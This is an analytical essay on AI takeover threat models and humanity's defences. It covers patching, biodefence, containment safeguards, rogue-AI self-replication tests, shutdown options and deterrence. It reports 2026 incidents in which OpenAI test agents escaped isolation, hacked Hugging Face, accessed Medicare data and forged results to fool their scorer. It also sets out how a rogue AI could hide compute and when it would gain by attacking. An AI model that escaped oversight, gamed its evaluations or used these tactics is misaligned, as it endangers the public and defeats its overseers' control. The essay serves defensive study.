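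Organisations have good reasons to be slow to install updates. Lohn cites the faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. A hospital can't restart its computers for every new update, and somebody has to check that the update won't break anything else. Lohn expects AI to help by testing updates and working through the backlog, and he suspects that defenders have more to gain from speed than attackers, who are already fast. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. Many would have to change who can approve an update, as well as buy better tools.

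Formal verification, which Buterin also relies on, avoids some of this work. Programmers write a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. In a later DARPA project, security experts who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's software could not reach the flight controls from there, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

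The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, fewer than the Linux kernel contains, would take about 69,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that effort, and Lohn argues that even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways in if a larger share of systems were provably secure. Formal proof is one of the few defenses that don't require defenders to be as clever as the attacker, but it works only if the specification is right and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Even then, an intruder can trick a person who has legitimate access.

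Companies can also give defenders a new model before everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams a less restricted version of Astra, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports. AISI's work suggests that openly available models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC thinks they will probably match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, so the defenders' head start has been shrinking. At the repair speed Verizon measured, many flaws would still be open when it ended. Larger projects, such as a British plan for an AI-run national cyber defense, may need five years, according to a news item alongside ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

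Early access helps defenders against criminals who have to wait for an open model, but not against a new model that is itself misaligned. The same is true of the head start that Pilz and colleagues described.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers if it can do defenders' tasks reliably and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. It calls this advantage far from guaranteed. The measurements so far support that caution, because AI can produce a repair in under an hour but most organisations cannot yet install one nearly so fast.

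### Bodies that can be infected

The two sides differ most in biology, because people can be infected and an AI can't. O'Keefe and Christiano both raised this point. Defenders have to protect eight billion bodies that they can't redesign, disconnect or restore from a backup.

Biological repairs also spread more slowly than software repairs. A software company can copy an update at almost no cost, but someone has to manufacture and deliver a vaccine dose for every person. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but regulators did not authorise any vaccine of this type until December. Testing and production took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved little time.

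The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says it is uncertain whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. In biology, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. It adds that much of the same knowledge is useful in medicine, which makes it hard to restrict. These findings concern people who misuse AI. An AI acting for itself would not need to get past a company's safeguards by asking the right questions, but it would need laboratories, materials and a way to do the physical work.

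The most promising defenses don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. Laboratories can sequence genetic material in sewage and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common, which could give warning before hospitals notice an unusual illness. A respirator filters particles from the air whatever organism they contain. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator reduces the particles its wearer inhales to a tenth, and a full-face one to a fiftieth. The air filters and germ-killing lamps that Buterin proposed would protect everyone in a building, including people who refuse to wear a respirator.

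These measures can multiply each other's effect, as layers do in computer security. If clean air removes three quarters of the particles in a workplace and a respirator removes nine tenths of the rest, a worker breathes in one fortieth as many. The people who run water, electricity and food supplies are few enough that a government could equip all of them in advance, and a society would be much harder to bring down if they kept working.

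However, the equipment has to be in place before an attack, and people have to know when to use it. Clean air and respirators also protect only against airborne threats. Barten and Martin hope for faster ways to detect outbreaks and make treatments, perhaps even vaccines that spread from person to person. They leave open whether such vaccines would be legal and whether the public would accept them. Their view that biology strongly favours the attacker seems right while almost none of these defences are installed, but would be much less certain if they were.

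### Killing everyone and taking power

An attacker who wants to kill every human being has to succeed everywhere, which is the position the saying assigns to the defender. People need only one group of survivors large enough to continue the species. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities, each with only a 1 percent chance of surviving. If their chances are independent, the probability that none survives is about 1 in 23,000. A superhuman AI could make their chances less independent, for example by sending machines to look for survivors, but that would be a long and visible campaign rather than one lucky attack.

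*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. It tests the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People are adaptable, spread over the whole planet, and so numerous that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 800,000 alive.

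They judged nuclear war very unlikely to kill everyone. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate manipulation, though either would be extremely hard to bring about and would probably give people time to notice and respond. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- access to important physical systems
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
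- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not find it out

Vermeer and colleagues make a good case that extinction would be unlikely to happen by accident. Their argument is weaker against an AI far more capable than any human planner, because it assumes people would notice a slow campaign and considers only methods that today's scientists can assess.

It also leaves largely open whether an AI could take power. A disease that left 800,000 scattered survivors would not meet the definition of extinction, but the survivors could hardly stop an AI from using the rest of the planet as it liked. An AI might also take power without killing many people. The ability to run without human maintenance would then matter least of the four requirements, because an AI that ruled people could make them keep the power stations going. It could therefore try to take power years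 before it could kill everyone and still keep running.

Taking power is also harder because it requires obedience. If the Brighton bomb had killed Thatcher, Britain would have had another prime minister within days. An AI that disabled a government or seized one weapon would still face other governments and armies that did not obey it. One successful attack can do terrible damage, but lasting control takes a series of them, against people who by then know they are under attack.

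### Hardening infrastructure

If a few targets matter far more than the rest, people could try to protect those against an opponent of any intelligence. RAND researchers propose this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* Their safeguards include keeping machines off all networks, enclosing them in metal cages that block radio signals, encrypting data, and limiting how much can pass in or out. These rely on physics and mathematics, where extra intelligence may not help an attacker. They would also work against criminals, hostile states and a company trying to seize power, so defenders wouldn't need to know in advance where the threat would come from.

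Each safeguard depends on people. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. People who know the key to an encrypted message can be tricked or pressured into revealing it. In informal role-playing experiments, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He often succeeded, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

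RAND's researchers answer that persuasion is uncertain, so a system can require several people to act together. Suppose opening a facility takes five people. If the AI has a 20 percent chance of persuading each, it succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If it has an 80 percent chance with each, it succeeds about a third of the time. If all five obeyed the same manager without question, requiring five people would add no protection, because the AI would have to fool only the manager.

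The number of facilities matters as much as the number of people needed to open each one. If there are 1,000 facilities that each require five people, and an AI has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each person, it has a 27 percent chance of opening at least one facility. Either requiring a sixth person or closing about four fifths of the facilities would reduce this to about 6 percent. Countries could therefore greatly reduce the risk by holding dangerous pathogens in fewer laboratories and giving fewer people the ability to launch weapons.

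Hardening is much less plausible for the whole economy because, as Byrnes found, defenders rarely own what they need to protect. Most owners don't expect an attack by a superintelligence and would not pay to prepare for one. Security experts would have to reassess each system repeatedly as AI improved, and they might not have years to do it. A hardened power grid also would not stop an AI from using a weapon based on science nobody had anticipated.

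Much of the useful defensive work is ordinary. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, retire equipment that nobody can repair or monitor, keep tested backups, and practise isolating a damaged network while keeping essential services running. Lohn notes that defenders can also limit the damage an intruder could do, however skilled it is, by keeping manual controls and paper ballots. AI may erode this protection, since a company that automates a plant may remove the manual controls, and its staff may forget how to use any that remain.

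## Whether an AI that has spread could be stopped

People could also respond to a rogue AI by finding it and switching it off. A rogue AI runs outside the control of any person or organisation, on computers that it has rented, stolen or persuaded someone to lend it. The people trying to shut it down would be the attackers, so any general advantage for defense would help the AI.

### What a rogue AI needs

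A trained model is a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. The file is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a fast office connection of one gigabit a second can send in a little over two hours. Computers that can run it are harder to get. The model would barely fit in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles.

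Cutting the electricity is the quickest way for people to act against an AI. A grid operator can disconnect a data centre within minutes, and the backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. But the operator has to know which building to disconnect, and that building may also hold a hospital's records or process a bank's payments.

Hardware also breaks. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day, and traced most of them to hardware faults. An AI that only had to keep running would be disrupted less, because a broken server would stop only the copies on it. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year and it could not replace any, more than half would still work after six years.

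The supply of new chips is easy to cut off, but doing so would take a long time to have an effect. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. If both companies stopped work, a rogue AI would find it much harder to grow. But if it already had enough chips for a plan that took a year, the shutdown would barely affect that plan.

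All of this depends on human labour. People mine the copper, drive the fuel trucks and replace the failed disks. Until robots can do these jobs, an AI that killed or drove away the people who do them would cut off its own supplies. This dependence is probably the strongest leverage people have, but they have to use it together, because one technician who walks out makes little difference if the AI can hire another.

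### Copies, concealment and helpers

An AI with copies in many countries can survive the loss of any one data centre. No government can order a shutdown everywhere, so every country where the AI was running would have to cooperate, including any that doubted the danger or hoped to use the AI.

Concealment weakens the other kinds of leverage. If an AI rents servers through a front company and pays its bills, it looks much like any other customer. The people who maintain those servers don't know what they are running, so they wouldn't think to stop. Other people might help knowingly, for money or because they agreed with the AI.

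An AI that has to hide would find it hard to run many copies of itself. On Karnofsky's assumptions about computing needs, a server with eight advanced chips could run at most 80 copies, so 800,000 copies would need at least 10,000 servers and about 100 megawatts. Spread over thousands of sites, that much equipment might escape notice, but each site would need a contract, a payment and someone to maintain the equipment, and any of these could reveal the AI. The copies would also have to send each other messages, which investigators might detect. Governments could make hiding harder by tracking where advanced chips go and requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

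### Tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests how well models could spread in this way. It divides self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying the model out of its developer's systems, installing it on new machines, and keeping it running there. Five models attempted 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks.

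The five models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put success on its self-replication tests at about 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025. An AI that succeeded at each of the four parts 60 percent of the time would complete all four about 13 percent of the time if it had one try at each. The tests were simplified, and nobody was trying to stop the models. But these models were much weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy in 2026, so the results probably understate what the best systems can now do.

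### The attack on Hugging Face

More recent evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep the test environment off the internet. The agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

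OpenAI invited outside investigators, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it.

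Hugging Face reacted fairly quickly, cutting off the agents' access on July 13, two days after they entered its main systems, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On July 16 it announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised only on July 20 that the agents were its own. Its staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating a different alert. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

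OpenAI says that around May 26 an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the security test but advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed a server, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

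OpenAI also needed nine days to switch the agents off, even though it owned or rented the computers, knew which models it was looking for and had the legal right to turn them off. It stopped the security test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything using that family of models. On July 29 it found one more version still running.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company said the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not see any personal health records.

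The Australian prime minister disclosed the breach in late September (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

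The search for other cases shows how much work it can take to recognise them. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to help review some 50 petabytes of records. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and sounds an alarm if they misuse the internet. Kwon said the monitoring had let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

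| Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems | OpenAI realises they are its own | 9 days |
| OpenAI team first sees forbidden activity | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 8 weeks |
| Model opens the Medicare portal | OpenAI finds out | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Model opens the Medicare portal | OpenAI tells Australia | 12 weeks |
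| Breach in New South Wales | OpenAI tells the state government | Within 48 hours |

### What the delays imply

Delays matter because a rogue AI could use them to grow. Suppose its computing power doubled every week, a rate invented for illustration. It would grow by about a fifth in two days, more than double in nine days, and grow 256-fold in eight weeks. At that rate, the difference between the second and third rows could decide whether a shutdown works.

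The OpenAI agents were not superhuman strategists, and there is no sign that they were trying to take power. They wrote thousands of messages on a board that OpenAI could read. Some did try to hide what they were doing. METR found successful small-scale forgeries in about 7 percent of the records it examined, but the agents had meant these to deceive the automatic scorer. An AI that had planned its escape with human investigators in mind would probably take longer to find and might not set off an alarm at all, so the times in the table are not an upper limit.

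But they aren't a fixed handicap for people either. OpenAI had the evidence in June but misjudged it, and better training and clearer rules can partly correct that kind of mistake. Part of the delay over Medicare came after the company already knew, while it waited to gather more facts. The 48 hours in New South Wales suggest that organisations can learn quickly once they expect this kind of incident, at least when the AI runs on a developer's own computers, where the developer can watch it.

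The agents' dependence on those computers probably limited the damage too. The attack on Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, though METR does not know why so many ended then. A system that had moved to its own machines could have kept going after its runs at OpenAI ended.

### An exercise with 50 players

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, simulated how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator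 played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

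The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces in case China also moved against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not do all of these at once, since it is hard to prepare for war with China while asking for its close cooperation.

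The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of important infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered.

In every run, players wanted to attack the AI once they knew about it, but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in every run said that international cooperation was vital and called for a private channel to China to be set up in advance. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need for any of this. In two runs, players disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

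Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, because the AI had spread so far. But RAND had written the scenario so that the AI had already succeeded in spreading, and no one played the AI or tested whether the proposed countermeasures would work. The exercise is better evidence of how officials would reason than of whether the AI could be stopped. It suggests that officials could spend the first week preparing to fight the wrong opponent, and a capable AI might encourage this by leaving evidence that pointed to China. The players also learned who the real opponent was after one week, which is fairly optimistic given that OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents.

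### A pulse from space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts, including the electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer looked for actions that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He assumed an AI that had spread or soon would, threatened people on a catastrophic scale, and could survive without human maintenance. The last assumption makes this a hard case for humanity's defenders, because they could not use the AI's need for human labour as leverage.

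A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a very fast pulse of radio energy, which creates a voltage in any metal that acts as an antenna. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts 500 volts across one centimetre of wire, enough to destroy many small components. Longer wires pick up more. Beyond a certain size, a larger warhead does not make the peak much stronger.

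One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its mainland at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. It would have to space them out, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

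Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The pulse would probably do the most harm to power lines and telecommunications, which people need at least as much as the AI does.

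If the pulse destroyed half of the AI's resources and four fifths of the humans', the ratio A / D in the first section's condition, s × A / D > r, would become 2.5 times as large, and people would be worse off than before. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If people knew which sites the AI was using, they could cut the power there instead and do far less harm.

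### Shutting down the internet

The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

One option is to shut down the routing system, through which networks share information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information at the same time, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

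Another is to disable the domain name system, which translates names that people can remember into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easiest of the three to arrange. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies kept by other servers had expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so it might be affected less than any other internet user.

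The last option is to disconnect cables. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Governments could probably disrupt a large majority of traffic by disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer does not think anyone could disconnect the whole internet in time to matter.

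Any of these would interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and much of the machinery that runs water and power systems. They would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove its copies, without the internet. An AI that had prepared for this might cope better than people would, for instance if each copy already had instructions for acting alone.

### Programs that hunt the AI

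Vermeer's third option uses AI against AI, in two forms. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would be programs that copy themselves onto any computer they can enter. They would use up its processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it.

Both would reach only the computers they could break into, and the rogue AI might have fixed the flaws they relied on. Digital vermin would also slow down or disable ordinary people's computers. Their designers could give the vermin an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

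If people restrict a hunter program enough to stay in control of it, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without those restrictions it may become a second rogue AI. However, the hunter could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to collect computing power from scattered machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be enough to make up for the restrictions. He considers hunter programs more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built one for this purpose and he calls the idea highly speculative.

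He suggests using the options in layers, with hunting programs first, then internet restrictions to stop the AI from spreading again, and the pulse only if everything else fails. Even this might not be enough, so he puts more weight on prevention and on plans that countries agree on before a crisis.

His pessimism applies to fast action by one country against an AI that is already everywhere. He deliberately left out cutting the power to particular data centres, isolating parts of networks, and anything that would require long negotiations with other governments. These measures are the most likely to work early on, when the AI has few copies and still needs people.

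### Whether one copy could outlast a shutdown

Containing an AI is a very different task from eliminating it. Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 copies on separate machines. Each week, people find and remove a share of the copies, and the rest double in number.

| Share removed each week | Copies after 4 weeks | Copies after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20,700 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 75% | 625 | 39 |
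| 90% | 16 | Fewer than 1 |

Because the copies double every week, people have to remove more than half of them each week to reduce their number. If their number grew by only 10 percent a week, removing a tenth of them each week would be enough to shrink it slightly. Making it harder to rent or steal computers slows this growth, so it can help as much as better detection.

The last few copies are the hardest to remove. If people had a 99.9 percent chance of finding each of 10,000 copies, independently of the others, they would miss about ten on average and would find them all only once in about 22,000 attempts. An AI trying to kill every human would face nearly the same odds if it had an independent 99 percent chance of wiping out each of a thousand isolated communities. But copies of one program have much more in common than human settlements do, so a method that detects one copy may detect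 them all, unless the AI has altered some of them to avoid detection.

Ordinary malicious software has survived efforts to eradicate it. A group of companies and researchers cut the Conficker worm off from its operators in 2009, yet hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it years later. It did little harm by then because it could no longer receive instructions, which a rogue AI would not need. But Conficker was small enough to run unnoticed on an office computer, while a model that requires a server with eight expensive chips could run undetected in far fewer places.

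That protection may weaken with time. If the computing power needed to run a hidden AI fell as sharply as the training costs that Pilz and colleagues described, a few servers might eventually do the work of hundreds.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found nothing that would reliably stop rogue AI systems from spreading on a large scale. They estimated that such systems could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5 percent of the market for one kind of email fraud. A rogue AI could buy chips through shell companies. After talking to specialists, they concluded that it could probably hide most of its computing in many small clusters if it competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

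A full shutdown would also be hard to keep up. Buterin's emergency measure, a cut of up to 99 percent in the world's available computing power, would have to reach the machines the AI was using. If a 99 percent cut missed them, an AI that had 0.01 percent of the world's computing power would then have about 1 percent of what was left. People would have switched off much of their defensive AI too. They would face growing pressure to turn computers back on, while a copy of the AI could be stored on a disconnected drive for years without electricity.

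A waiting copy is harmless, however, because it can't earn money, make plans or respond to events until someone or something starts it. If people used the time to fix software, track chips and improve detection, they would be better prepared for the copy when it started than when it hid. If the AI and its opponents were nearly evenly matched, a few surviving copies would be a lasting problem for the police, somewhat like a skilled criminal gang. If the AI were overwhelmingly superior, a single working copy might find helpers and rebuild, so removing nearly every copy would be worth much less.

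People can also keep copies on purpose. If a developer has released the model for download, nobody can recall every copy, and one enthusiast with the right hardware could start it again after a shutdown. A government might save a copy to study or to use against its rivals. Removing the AI completely would then require persuading or compelling everyone who has a copy to delete it.

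## Which ideas from military strategy still hold

A misaligned AI would be very hard to remove once it had spread, so it would be much better to prevent it from attacking. Military strategists have long experience of preventing attacks and of surviving those they fail to prevent, but that experience comes from conflicts between states. Each of their main ideas depends on conditions that a misaligned AI may not meet.

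### When an attack is worth trying

Deterrence means convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Deterrence by punishment threatens to destroy something the attacker values, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND adds the option of making it more attractive not to attack.

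Suppose an AI expects to get 10 percent of what it wants if it keeps obeying people, everything if it attacks and wins, and nothing if it attacks and loses. On average, an attack would get it a share of what it wants equal to its chance of winning, so it attacks only if that chance is above 10 percent.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose. If obedience would get it only 1 percent of what it wants, it attacks at any chance above 1 percent. More generally, let c be what the AI gets by complying and f what it has left after a failed attack. It attacks when

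p > (c − f) / (1 − f).

| What the AI gets by complying (c) | What it has left after failing (f) | Chance of winning above which it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% |

Denial works by lowering p, punishment by lowering f, and better treatment by raising c. In the fourth row, the AI loses nothing by failing, so any chance of winning is enough reason to attack. Mueller makes the same point about states, that denial depends on what an attacker stands to lose as well as on its odds. An attacker that would lose little has little reason not to try, even when it will almost certainly fail.

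The example assumes that the AI values each extra percent equally. An AI that was nearly satisfied with a little would be easier to deter. If getting a tenth of what it wanted were worth a third as much to it as getting everything, it would attack only if its chance of winning were above a third. An AI that valued nothing short of complete control would attack however small its chance of winning.

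### Threatening to punish

The threat of punishment can deter an AI only if the AI has something to lose, believes that people would carry out the threat, and cannot disable their means of retaliation first.

The AI about to be replaced fails the first condition because it expects almost nothing even if it doesn't attack, so it has little to lose if it is deleted after a failed attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. More severe threats would have done little to deter Japan, because its leaders already considered the alternative to war intolerable.

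The second condition is hard to meet because carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it. Mueller explains that nuclear threats work despite this because even a small chance of catastrophic loss is frightening. An AI with copies in many countries might not face such a loss from any one strike. People could threaten to cut the power to every large data centre, but the AI would know how much this would hurt them and might expect them to back down.

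A government could make its threat more believable by automating it, so that nobody could back down. Mueller mentions the extreme version, the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn. Automating a threat against an AI would be reckless, because the AI might break into the machine and disable it or set it off.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Mueller thinks attackers who expect to stay hidden may be very difficult to deter, although attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. A misaligned AI could also make its attack look like the work of a state.

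Fearon's argument suggests that missile submarines would survive an AI's first strike, but their missiles are of little use against an opponent without cities. Grid operators and cloud companies can retaliate more effectively by cutting off the AI's machines, but they depend on ordinary telephones and networks, which a capable AI would probably attack first.

The threat of punishment could deter an AI about as capable as its human opponents if it had something to lose and ran on computers people could find. A clearly superior AI could avoid most punishments by spreading to other computers and hiding, and an overwhelmingly superior one would have no reason to fear them.

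### Making an attack unlikely to succeed

Denial requires less of the defender. People only have to make the AI's chance of winning low enough, and the AI has to recognise this. They don't have to identify the AI, communicate with it or convince it of their resolve. Mueller points out that such measures are mostly unconditional. A government that has already fortified its power grid doesn't have to persuade anyone that it will do so later.

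Denial has the disadvantage that the defender must pay for defenses in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. It also deters only some AI systems. Suppose better defenses cut the chance of a successful attack from 16 to 8 percent. They would deter an AI if complying is worth as much to it as a 10 percent chance of success, but not an AI that is about to be replaced and has little to gain by complying. Offering the second AI a somewhat better future might do more to deter it than more spending on defense.

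People can also make the AI unsure whether a chance to escape is real. Suppose nine out of ten apparent chances are tests, and the AI can't tell which. A plan that would work half the time in a real opening has a 5 percent chance overall, so the AI does better to comply if complying gets it 10 percent of what escaping would. But Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can frequently tell when people are testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result. More capable systems will probably be better at spotting tests, which would gradually remove the uncertainty that deters them.

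Denial is therefore the most dependable form of deterrence when the two sides are about equally strong. It can still work against a clearly superior AI if the defenses are very good and the AI has a lot to lose. When the AI's superiority is overwhelming, denial fails almost by definition. An AI with a 99 percent chance of winning would gain from obeying only if people let it have more than 99 percent of what it wants.

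### Striking first

Deterrence can also fail because each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will get the upper hand, and the AI expects that they may try to shut it down. Both might have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

Suppose peace is worth 0.5 to the AI, attacking first is worth 0.4, and being attacked first is worth 0.1. If there is a chance q that people will attack while it waits, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4q, which is less than 0.4 when q is above 25 percent. The AI would then attack even if it thought people would probably leave it alone. People face a similar calculation, and any precaution one side takes can make the other think an attack is more likely.

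Now suppose the AI could absorb a human attack and still be left with 0.35. It would then strike first only if it thought people were more than 67 percent likely to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a surprise attack less tempting in this way by putting missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find.

The military remedy of making an adversary secure against attack, so that it has less reason to strike first, would be dangerous with a misaligned AI. The AI would be secure against a human attack only if it had copies that people could not switch off. Those copies would remove its main reason to strike early and might make it less likely to attack, but people could no longer stop it if it later decided to attack anyway.

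Jervis found that the security dilemma between states gets worse when offensive and defensive steps look alike, and the same applies between people and an AI. An AI that copies itself to other machines to avoid deletion takes the same step it would take to prepare an attack. Likewise, people who practise shutting down every data centre in an emergency are also practising a first strike against the AI.

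In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a related problem between states. The same program can plan deliveries or coordinate drones, and both civilians and armies use AI so widely that inspectors could check its military use only by seeing a country's secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to use distinct hardware or identifying marks. This could reassure governments about each other, but they would learn little from it about an AI's own intentions, because a system good at finding software flaws can use that skill to repair them or to break in.

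Some precautions do not have this problem. Mueller notes that many measures for recovering from an attack pose little or no threat to anyone else. Air filters, backups and manual controls protect people without threatening any AI, so people can install as many as they like without giving an AI a new reason to attack.

First strikes are most tempting before the AI is secure. Rendall and colleagues think that people's only chance of stopping it would come before it reached superintelligence, so the pressure to act would grow as that point approached. Once the AI was overwhelmingly superior, it would have little to fear from waiting and could attack when it chose.

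### Surprise and warning

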